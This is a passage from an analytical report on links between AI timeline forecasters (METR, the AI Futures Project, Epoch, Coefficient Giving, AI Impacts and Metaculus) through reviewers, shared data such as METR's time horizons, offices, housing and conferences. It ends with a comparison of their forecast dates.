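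FutureSearch's role was to provide an outside view, which it did to some extent. The forecasts were for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and the combined forecast of three FutureSearch forecasters was 2033. But the FutureSearch forecasters estimated the same list of remaining obstacles as Jurkovic and Lifland. They also shared Lifland's estimate of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks.

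Reviewers are a much larger group. The project says hundreds of people reviewed the text, and it names 79 who agreed to be acknowledged. It doesn't list their employers, but at least six of them have had a role at another producer.

| Reviewer | Role at another producer |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient Giving at the time; METR later; probable Epoch board member in 2026 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Coefficient Giving until October 2025 |
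| Lukas Finnveden | Coefficient Giving from September 2022, leaving date unknown |
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | Epoch by March 2026; METR by November 2026 |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser to Epoch in 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | METR, after Redwood Research |

If a review counts as a tie regardless of when the reviewer held a role at the other producer, the AI Futures Project gains links to METR and Coefficient Giving. This raises the number of linked pairs among the six producers from nine to eleven out of fifteen. If the reviewer must be known to have held that role in April 2025, only Cotra and Carlsmith qualify, and the number is ten.

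How these ties are drawn matters even more than the dates. Connecting everyone to everyone else would turn four authors and 79 reviewers into 3,403 pairs. Connecting each reviewer only to the authors gives 316 pairs and makes more sense, because reviewers normally send comments to authors and may not know who else has a copy of the paper.

titotal, a pseudonymous critic of the timelines forecast, wrote that some of its reviewers saw only parts of it. Someone pointed out in reply that the team had shared the full draft and the background research with one reviewer, Gary Marcus, so it would be more accurate to say that he read only parts. Marcus is also one of the best-known sceptics of claims about rapid AI progress, and being listed as a reviewer doesn't mean that he agreed. Zvi, who later commented on the team's revised dates, is also listed. Reviewing a draft is evidence of contact but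 weak evidence of influence in either direction, so a map should keep reviewers separate from coauthors.

### Links that author lists miss

Tom Davidson was an adviser on Epoch's early work, so a coauthor network could easily miss his part in it. A method that both Epoch and Open Philanthropy used is a clearer sign of exchange between them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method through three forecasts of AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050. Davidson based his estimate of the computation AGI requires on the same approach, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and got 2040. Epoch's GATE model does much the same and gives 2034 with its median settings.

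The three dates differ by sixteen years, so forecasters can use the same method and still disagree. But if the brain is a poor guide to the computation AGI needs, all three dates are wrong for the same reason. Counting coauthors would not show this shared weakness, because the forecasts would count as three separate works.

AI Impacts' expert surveys need a different rule. AI Impacts writes the questions, and the machine-learning researchers who answer them supply the dates. A coauthor from another producer could therefore influence the wording without supplying a forecast, but wording matters a good deal. According to the same account of forecasting methods, the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on how it defined AGI, and asking for probabilities instead of years also changed the answers greatly.

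Formal coauthorship captures little of the contact between these organisations. The *AI 2027* bylines contain no confirmed link between any two of the six, although the reviewer list and shared methods show that their people knew each other's work well.

### Network studies of AI safety

The closest published study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), measures how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI, but safety researchers concentrate on controlling powerful systems, and ethics researchers on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They kept the 4,564 authors with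 at least two papers and labelled each as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their work.

Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two fields. They compared this with chance in two ways, by repeatedly shuffling the field labels among authors (a permutation test) and by rewiring the network at random. Chance very rarely produced as much separation in either test. Researchers in different fields were also harder to connect through coauthors. Chains of five steps linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

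The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. These percentages imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each tie between the two, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83.1%, are internal. The figures agree this closely only if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe people who had already specialised, and is weak evidence about the half who had published in both fields.

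Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers rather than from dependence on a few go-betweens. Similarly, seven people may account for all the known staff ties among six forecasting producers simply because a few people in any small field hold many posts.

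These results can't be used to study forecasters separately, because the labels have no category for them and the sample leaves out preprints, journals, company reports and websites. Once the dataset is public, someone could search it for known forecasters, but would mostly find their technical papers. The method would work well on a hand-collected list of forecasts, particularly the comparison of each result with a shuffled network.

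### From METR's chart to a forecast date

The strongest link between METR and the AI Futures Project is the project's use of METR's time horizons, which would not appear in a coauthor network. The December 2025 version of the project's model used these time horizons in four steps.

1. METR estimates each AI model's time horizon and publishes the results.
2. The forecasters relate the horizon to "effective compute", the amount of computation it would take to train an equally capable model with today's methods.
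3. They judge how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and extend the trend to find the effective compute that corresponds to it.
4. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to AI researchers, and reports when it reaches that level.

METR's data mattered just as much in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one started from METR's estimate of a 15-minute horizon at 80% success and assumed that the horizon would double about every 4.5 months. The second started from progress on RE-Bench and added time for the remaining obstacles. They estimated the size of one of these obstacles from trends on METR's tasks. Both methods pointed to 2027 as one of the most likely years, but both relied on METR's measurements.

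The AI Futures team also uses Epoch's data. In December 2025 it cited Epoch's revenue figures for leading AI companies, about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, and the team gave this calculation some weight in its overall views. By August 2026 the team was using revenue as one of three ways to set the requirement for an automated coder. It now estimated revenue from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a tenfold rise for every 15 points, and used the index as its model's main scale of ability.

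The third method, which the team liked best, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". They use different evidence, and he says he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters would be. He also assumed slower growth in the speed-up partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, and the team concedes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

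If Epoch's index overstated all progress by the same proportion, the error would largely cancel out in the revenue method, because the forecasters would also find less revenue growth per index point. An error that affected only the newest models would not cancel out and would change the forecast dates. Such errors are a current concern because Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026. Alexander Barry has worked on both the index and METR's horizons, so the two may come to share modelling choices as well as users.

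The two measures provide some check on each other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. Both measures show faster progress in the same year, though the size and timing differ. According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. AI developers also contribute to the measures. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* discloses that Google DeepMind researchers collaborated on the work behind the index, and that the work received funding from Google DeepMind.

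Other forecasters use METR's series directly. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year and takes this as a sign that AGI may be about three years away. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee describes forecasts for 2026 that started from the same series and soon looked too conservative.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which shows how an error in a shared input spreads. The number *b* in METR's curve sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the curve that best matched the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software was instead maximising

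C × (fit to the results) − b²

with C set at 10. The last term penalises steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

For the strongest models, a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer, which had made their 50% horizons too long. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A flatter curve also drops below 80% sooner, so METR had generally understated 80% horizons.

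A simple forecast shows what this does to dates. If a model's horizon is *h*, the milestone needs a horizon of *H*, and horizons double every *D* months, the milestone is

D × log₂(H/h)

months away. Suppose a correction cuts *h* from 15 hours to 12. The wait grows by D × log₂(15/12), which is 1.3 months if *D* is four. The result doesn't depend on *H*, so every forecaster using the same doubling time has to move by the same 1.3 months, whatever the milestone and whether or not they know each other.

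If the correction lowers the newest model's horizon by 20% and leaves older models' horizons unchanged, it also raises the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.2, because growth over the past two years was slower than it looked. For a milestone that needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, the lower horizon and longer doubling time together extend the wait from 28 months to 31.

This calculation applies to forecasts based on the 50% horizon. The AI Futures team sets its requirement for an automated coder at 80% success. The correction raised current models' 80% horizons, which brings the date closer, but it raised older models' 80% horizons by more, which makes the trend less steep and pushes the date back. It is hard to say which effect is larger without rerunning the model. One mistake can therefore move a forecast based on the 50% horizon and one based on the 80% horizon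 in opposite directions, so forecasters who share a source won't necessarily be wrong in the same direction.

The correction seems to have had little effect. A month later, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half and gave four reasons, none of which was the correction. They had adopted a new version of METR's tasks, added new models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, all of which again relied on METR. The fourth reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. By the same formula, that moves the date about six months earlier.

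A single judgement can shift a forecast by more than a decade. A commenter replying to titotal changed one setting in the December model, so that each doubling of the horizon took as much progress as the last instead of getting easier. This moved the arrival of the automated coder from late 2030, under Lifland's settings, to 2042.

METR's data may contain larger errors than the one it fixed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that it measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. METR calculates that allowing for noise in task lengths could reduce the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though it is very unsure of this figure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the results rest on a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If that is right, the field's personal connections affect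 the data as well as the forecasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it times as contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average. That partly answers the objection, but most of them attended leading universities, so they are hardly typical programmers.

Even these errors would have a limited effect on dates if they applied equally to every model. Halving all the horizons would delay the dates by one doubling, or about four months. A mismatch between METR's tasks and real work could delay them more. Naam estimates that METR's scale overshoots real research tasks by a factor of 33, which would amount to five doublings, or about twenty months. But forecasters may already have allowed for such a gap. In 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, but he set the requirement on METR's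 scale at ten years, twenty times as long. Adding the full twenty months to his date would therefore correct for much of the same gap twice.

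## Shared cities, offices, houses and conferences

Forecasters can also change each other's minds in casual conversations, which usually leave no published record. The nearest substitute is a record of where people work, live and meet. It shows who had the chance to talk, but seldom whether they did or whether anyone changed a forecast afterwards.

### Where each producer works

Job adverts are the best source on location, since employers have to tell applicants where they would work, and METR's are the clearest. In 2024, according to its *Technical Recruiter* advert, METR had a coworking space in Berkeley and wanted its recruiter there at least half the time. In April 2025 it preferred research engineers to work in Berkeley but offered hybrid or remote work. By June 2026, Berkeley was the only location METR (2026) gave for an infrastructure engineer. According to its *Member of Technical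 Staff, Evaluation Execution* advert that August, METR's technical staff come to the Berkeley office three to five days a week. These adverts are for different jobs, so METR hasn't necessarily become stricter, but most of its technical staff evidently see one another several times a week.

The AI Futures Project gives no city on its website, so the evidence for its location comes from press reports. In Antena 3's *Clădirea de birouri unde „pesimiștii AI” se adună pentru a prezice Apocalipsa*, a Romanian news story about researchers in a single Berkeley office block, Jonas Vollmer speaks for the project alongside Chris Painter of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. It is unclear from the story which of their employers rent space there. The story is also partly out of date, because Vollmer is not on the team list that the project published in November 2026. Brendan Halstead, one of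 the seven people on that list, is finishing a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, across the country from Berkeley.

AI Impacts is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, but it has only one researcher. According to AI Impacts, one of its two support staff is a contractor who lives in Ontario.

Epoch AI is mostly remote. Its June 2025 job advert, *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking*, describes a fully remote role, and *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, from a year later, offers to pay for coworking space near the researcher's home. Epoch also has an office in Berkeley, and in March 2026 it promised all staff at least 20 days' access a year. New hires that summer had a financial reason to move, since the salary range in Epoch's *Head of People* is about 25% higher for someone who works in the Bay Area office than for someone elsewhere. Epoch was then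 planning to grow from about 30 people to about 70 within eight months, so any estimate of the share of staff in Berkeley will soon be out of date.

Remote work makes an organisation's official address a poor guide to who meets whom. If a share *p* of one organisation's staff and a share *q* of another's work in the same city, the chance that two people, one picked at random from each organisation, both work there is *pq*. If nine tenths of METR's staff and a quarter of Epoch's worked in Berkeley, that chance would be 0.9 × 0.25, or about 23%, even though a map would show both offices in the same city.

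Even that overstates contact, because people in the same city may rarely share a room. Two METR colleagues who each come in on four random days a week are both there about 3.2 days a week, or nearly 150 days in a 46-week working year. A remote Epoch employee who spent 20 working days in Berkeley would be in town for about 16 of a given METR employee's office days, and the two might never enter the same building.

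Coefficient Giving's AI staff are harder to locate. In early 2026 it had offices in San Francisco and Washington, and coworking hubs in New York and London, according to its job advert *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*. Its location preferences vary by job. It strongly preferred someone in the San Francisco Bay Area for a grantmaking job that involved working on AI companies' safety frameworks and supporting organisations such as METR. But it might take an exceptional candidate from elsewhere who would travel to the Bay Area about once a month, according to *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*. In March 2026 it offered remote work in many countries for another program officer post. The new team described in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, from July, will work in person in Washington.

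These adverts are evidence of where Coefficient Giving wants its next employees to be based, and its existing ones may live elsewhere. But its willingness to pay for monthly travel to the Bay Area strongly suggests that it thinks the people it needs to meet are there.

Here is how the six compare.

| Producer | Location | Date of evidence | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Office in Berkeley | August 2026 | How many staff work remotely |
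| AI Futures Project | Berkeley, from press reports | Before November 2026 | Where the present team works |
| AI Impacts | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley | November 2026 | How often its researcher is there |
| Epoch AI | Remote, with an office in Berkeley | Summer 2026 | Share of staff in the Bay Area |
| Coefficient Giving | Offices in San Francisco and Washington | July 2026 | Where its current AI staff work |
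| Metaculus forecasters | No common workplace | | Where nearly all of them live |

As with staff ties, the number of linked pairs depends on how a link is defined. If any base in the Bay Area counts, all the producers except Metaculus are linked to one another, making ten of the fifteen possible pairs. Requiring a base in Berkeley removes Coefficient Giving and leaves six pairs. Also treating Epoch as remote leaves three. If a press report is not sufficient evidence of the AI Futures Project's base, the only remaining pair is METR and AI Impacts.

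All ten pairs are connected by more than location. Eight have shared a staff member, adviser or contributor at some point, and reviewers of *AI 2027* connect the other two, the AI Futures Project with METR and with Coefficient Giving. This overlap would be expected if people change jobs more readily within a city than between cities. It makes location hard to separate from employment history as an explanation for agreement, though location may still indicate how often connected people meet.

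### Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford used to be the other obvious centre. The Future of Humanity Institute, where several people who are now at the producers once worked, closed in April 2024. Forethought, the nonprofit that employs Epoch's board member Tom Davidson, is still based in the city. It lists thirteen people, including Davidson and Zach Stein-Perlman, a former contributor to AI Impacts, but doesn't give each person's location. Davidson probably works in Oxford, but a dataset should record that as an inference.

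None of the six producers has its main office in Oxford, so the city is connected to them only through individuals. Looking only at 2026 would understate Oxford's importance, because people who shared an institute there for years still know each other after its closure. Much less is publicly known about shared offices in Oxford than in Berkeley. Forethought mentions seminar-room conversations on its podcast, but doesn't name any organisation it shares a building with.

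### Constellation and Lighthaven

The largest shared workplace in the field is Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley. In March 2025 it occupied five floors of a downtown office building and hosted research organisations, individual members and visitors, according to Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*. Its leaders come from the same circles as its users. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving, Constellation reports. An earlier chief executive co-founded Redwood Research, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*.

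Besides providing desks for its members, Constellation runs fellowships and retreats, gives office space to new organisations, and employs a chef whose meals are meant to bring people together. It helps run research fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, so some people from the companies that forecasters write about pass through the same centre. Another programme brings in senior decision-makers to hear about the risks of AI. A forecaster with a desk there could therefore meet colleagues, sources and readers in the same week.

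It is less clear which forecast producers belong to Constellation. Constellation publishes endorsements from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch. Sevilla wrote that "Every lunch sparks rich discussions about AI's future", and that Constellation was one of the most stimulating intellectual spaces he had been part of. He had evidently spent time there, but neither endorsement is dated, and neither man mentions being a member. METR's coworking space in 2024 was quite likely Constellation, since both were in Berkeley and Constellation hosts whole research organisations, but METR didn't name the building.

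Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, a Spanish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Constellation as the headquarters from which people who warn of an AI apocalypse coordinate. It traces Constellation to effective altruism and to the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. This history helps explain why so many people there take the same risks seriously. But "headquarters" implies that someone gives orders, and the fact that dozens of tenants share a building is poor evidence of that.

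Constellation itself provides better evidence that the building affects what people think. In an appeal to donors, Constellation claims that many researchers say collaborating there improved their research or even changed its direction. Elsewhere it claims that some papers exist only because their authors met there. These claims are advertising, and the papers it features are technical studies of language models, not forecasts of AI progress. Even so, the benefit it offers members is the kind of influence that would make their forecasts less independent.

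Constellation also selects its members, and Lauren Mangla, the AI Futures Project's managing director, used to make strategic decisions about membership. If the people who choose members prefer applicants who already expect AI to be powerful and dangerous, members will agree on a good deal when they join. Comparing each member's forecasts from before and after joining would help separate the effect of selection from members' influence on one another, but Constellation would have to publish joining dates.

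Visitors make ties even harder to count. Constellation hosted over 100 people a week in September 2025, according to its *Programs Team Manager*, and by May 2026 it put the figure at over 200. If everyone there in a given week counted as tied to everyone else, the number of ties would rise from 4,950 to 19,900, even if nobody had become closer to anyone. Hundreds more people come for short visits each year, and giving one talk there is very different from eating there daily.

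A sensible rule would count tenants and individual members as tied for as long as they have a desk, and leave out people who came for a day. Visiting fellows fall in between. They stay for three to six months and receive housing, weekday meals and a workspace, according to Constellation's *Visiting Fellow*. Six months of shared meals is surely long enough to count as a tie, with the dates recorded.

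Lighthaven is an event venue, also in Berkeley. According to LessWrong, Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the forum, has operated the campus since 2023. Lighthaven has hosted MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; Manifest, a conference about forecasting and prediction markets; and LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers.

A booking at Lighthaven is weak evidence of social overlap. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, the owners offered lower prices to projects they thought good for the world, but also rented the seven buildings to many other groups to cover their costs. Typical prices were $100 to $250 per person per day. A company might choose it for a retreat because the garden is pleasant. Knowing which event a forecaster attended is useful, and knowing the venue adds little.

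### Shared homes

The best-documented shared home in this field housed Holden Karnofsky, executive director of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its write-up of a grant recommendation announced in March 2017. The grant would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

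One resident of the house ran an organisation that later published some of the best-known reports on AI timelines. Another, Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. A third, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, whose models METR now tests.

According to the write-up, Open Philanthropy wanted to work with a leading AI developer and thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It based this view largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It didn't specify who had advised what, and it had also consulted other organisations. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were both in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other, which Open Philanthropy expected to make communication more productive. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

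OpenAI's and Open Philanthropy's views converged on one question. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI widely and thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might be important. By 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to that position, and Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining clear disagreement. Connected people could have changed each other's minds, or the two groups could have noticed the same problem independently. The question also concerned strategy, not when powerful AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions and to disagree in future.

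The disclosure is almost no evidence of who lives together in 2026. It doesn't give the date the three moved in together or how long they stayed. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy switched to recording such relationships internally by default, so the lack of later disclosures isn't evidence that its staff stopped living with people at other organisations.

Reporters have written that people who worry about AI meet online and often end up as housemates in Berkeley's group houses. This is plausible, but the reports don't show how common it is. Magazines cover houses with famous residents and are unlikely to mention two junior analysts who share a flat. Readers who know of one famous household may therefore overestimate how many people in the field live together, while a researcher who counts only published cases will underestimate it.

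Suppose a map covers ten forecasters in Berkeley, who form 45 pairs, and the public record shows that three of them share a house, which accounts for three pairs. Unless the other seven have said where they live, the remaining 42 pairs are unknown, and it would be wrong to enter them as zeros. The share of pairs who live together was therefore at least 3/45, or 7%, on the date of the disclosure.

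Investigating who lives with whom to fill those gaps would be a bad idea. An address adds nothing to a study of forecasts and could put residents at risk. Public property records, party photographs and forum gossip can suggest who shares a home, but none of those people agreed to have that information compiled. A fair rule is to use only what residents or their employers have chosen to publish, and to record only that two people shared a home on a given date. Romantic relationships belong in the dataset only where an employer has disclosed one as a possible conflict of interest, as Open Philanthropy did.

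Each producer could better measure shared housing by anonymously asking its staff whether they live with anyone who works at another producer, and publishing only the total. That would show whether shared housing is common enough to matter without naming any household.

### Comparing conference speaker lists

Conferences are easier to study because organisers publish speakers' names. They matter most for an organisation like Epoch, whose staff work remotely and so don't meet people from other producers in shared offices. Epoch pays for staff to attend relevant conferences and holds three retreats a year.

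The Manifest conference series attracts people who forecast as a hobby or a profession. Effective Altruism Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, also covers subjects such as global health and animal welfare. The Curve is a conference series where people with different views on the future of AI discuss contentious questions. Its founder, Rachel Weinberg, now works on events at Constellation, so the people who organise the field's meetings are also a small group.

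The first step is to save each event's list as it stood on the day, because organisers reuse their websites and speakers drop out. The next steps are to match names and employers, as for staff lists, and calculate the Jaccard index as before.

The index wouldn't be very informative about forecasters, though. If two events shared 15 speakers and only four of them worked for a producer, the index would mostly reflect journalists, podcasters and popular writers, who speak at a lot of conferences. A more useful measure is the number of events at which both producers in a pair had a speaker. For Effective Altruism Global, only sessions on AI should count. Otherwise, a malaria talk by someone from Coefficient Giving would connect Coefficient Giving's AI forecasters to METR's.

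Chance accounts for many of these shared appearances. Suppose METR and Epoch each sent speakers to six of the same nine events. They would have to overlap at three or more, and if each had picked its six at random, they would overlap at four on average (6 × 6/9). Four joint appearances would therefore not be evidence of a special relationship. Six might be, but the other three events could also have had no session on AI.

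Two people on the same conference programme may never have met. A debate between two forecasters is good evidence that they have heard each other's arguments, but appearing together on a list of 400 names is hardly evidence of that. The weighting used for large employers and long author lists also works here. At some events, attendees can run their own sessions, which the official programme may omit, and outsiders can't see who talked informally.

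The larger problem is that organisers often invite people because they disagree. If Kokotajlo appeared at The Curve with someone who expects AI progress to take many decades, a simple count would record the same tie as for two old friends, so it would be a poor predictor of agreement. Recording each session's format helps, because a joint talk suggests that the speakers have worked together, while a debate suggests that the organiser expected them to differ. Debates may still make forecasts less independent, since a good opponent can change a forecaster's mind, but they also give outsiders a chance to catch mistakes.

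### Forecasters with no address

Most of these methods fail for Metaculus because many of its users have pseudonyms, and an account name doesn't show where someone lives, which office they work in or which conferences they speak at. Its users are almost certainly more spread out geographically than METR's staff, which would make Metaculus a useful comparison for studying whether working in Berkeley affects forecasts.

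The comparison would be imperfect because people who work in Berkeley can also open accounts, and under a pseudonym they could not be told apart from a hobbyist in Nairobi. The hobbyist may also be less independent of Berkeley than the distance suggests. Anyone who extrapolates METR's chart will share its errors, whether they found it online or work down the hall from the people who made it.

Some pseudonymous users might be identifiable from their writing style or posting hours, but the rule for housing should apply here too. People who haven't linked an account to their name have chosen to keep the two separate, so the dataset should list their location as unknown. This leaves the five of the fifteen pairs that involve Metaculus without a value for place.

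## How far their forecasts agree

Connections between forecasters matter for readers only if the connected people also make similar forecasts. Published dates alone are a poor guide to whether they do, because forecasters may name the same year for different events, or name different years while expecting much the same things from AI.

### Making forecasts comparable

The dates in two forecasts can be compared only if both forecasts are about the same event. "AGI" is a poor label for such an event because people disagree about whether it already exists. Dean Ball argued that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, more or less counted as AGI, at least under OpenAI's definition, which Cotra (2026) quotes in *Self-sufficient AI* as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, but she and Ball could agree about what the model can do and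 still disagree about whether to call it AGI. She suggested a clearer milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thought it plausible within five to ten years.

An automated coder has to replace one profession inside an AI company. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so its date also depends on how fast businesses adopt it and how governments respond. One person could reasonably forecast 2029 for the first and 2040 for the second, and a table that listed both dates under "AGI" would show a false disagreement of eleven years. Forecast dates can differ by years even when the labels are similar. In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each.

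Adding a fixed number of years doesn't turn a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of another. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt's median dates for a milestone in AI research and a later one, in which AI matches top experts at nearly everything, are about 3.5 years apart. Yet he expects the second to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035. He explains that each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate, so the medians are further apart than the typical gap between the milestones.

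The forecasts being compared also need to be from the same time. An April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their new medians were about two years apart, but comparing Kokotajlo's new date with Lifland's old one would give a gap of more than three and a half years.

Differences in the conditions that forecasts assume are easier to miss. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that they didn't. It then decided that all its forecasts would be for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive policies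 to slow AI development. If governments do step in to slow AI, both sets of forecasts could be off by years even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

A forecaster's independent impression, meaning what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, can differ from their view after adjusting for what others think. Kokotajlo's August forecast is an example. In the simple version of his method, AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, and the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would shorten the forecast to 15 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, so their opinions account for up to six months of his date. A reader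 who then treats their agreement with him as independent is counting part of their view twice.

Forecasters also adjust the output of their own models, which is different from deferring to a colleague. Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland has long set his dates later than his models' to allow for mistakes he hasn't noticed. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he gave 2030. A table of what people believe should use the adjusted figures, but a study of whether they reached those beliefs independently needs the unadjusted ones, which forecasters seldom publish.

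### The current forecasts

In the forecasts below, Cotra and Greenblatt both use "parity" to mean the point at which an organisation would lose less by firing all its human workers in a field than by going back to the AI of 2020. Thomas Kwa of METR built a model of when AI will automate AI research, and he describes its assumptions as deliberately conservative in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so METR's and the AI Futures Project's figures are not independent here. Ege Erdil gave his date in an essay that Epoch AI published.

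For contrast, the table includes a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 and reported on in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The differences in the third column are all differences in definition.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2 April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 | Unclear on slowdowns |
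| Lifland, AI Futures Project | 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear on slowdowns |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035) | No slowdown |
| Every forecaster at the AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: AI researchers alone do better than the best humans without AI | By the end of 2027 | No slowdown, under the August rule |
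| Cotra, METR | By April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | As Greenblatt reports it |
| Cotra, METR | By April 2026 | Parity in producing AI, including the physical industry behind it | Mid-2032 | As Greenblatt reports it |
| Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, now at METR | April 2026 | Parity in AI research and development | Early 2031 | Ordinary regulation only |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Parity in producing AI and in winning wars | Late 2034 | Ordinary regulation only |
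| Kwa, METR | 10 February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | Model output, at current growth rates |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The site's own criteria |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | The site's own, stricter criteria |
| Erdil, in an Epoch essay | 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 | |
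| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Only if it arrives before 2100 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* doesn't fit the table because it forecasts what AI will be able to do by a set year instead of forecasting a date. Epoch extends trends on existing benchmarks and expects that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians formalise proof sketches. Someone who expects full automation in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept this forecast.

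The April medians for an automated coder are already out of date. By November, the whole AI Futures team expected a superhuman AI researcher, which looks like a harder milestone, sooner than either man had expected an automated coder in April.

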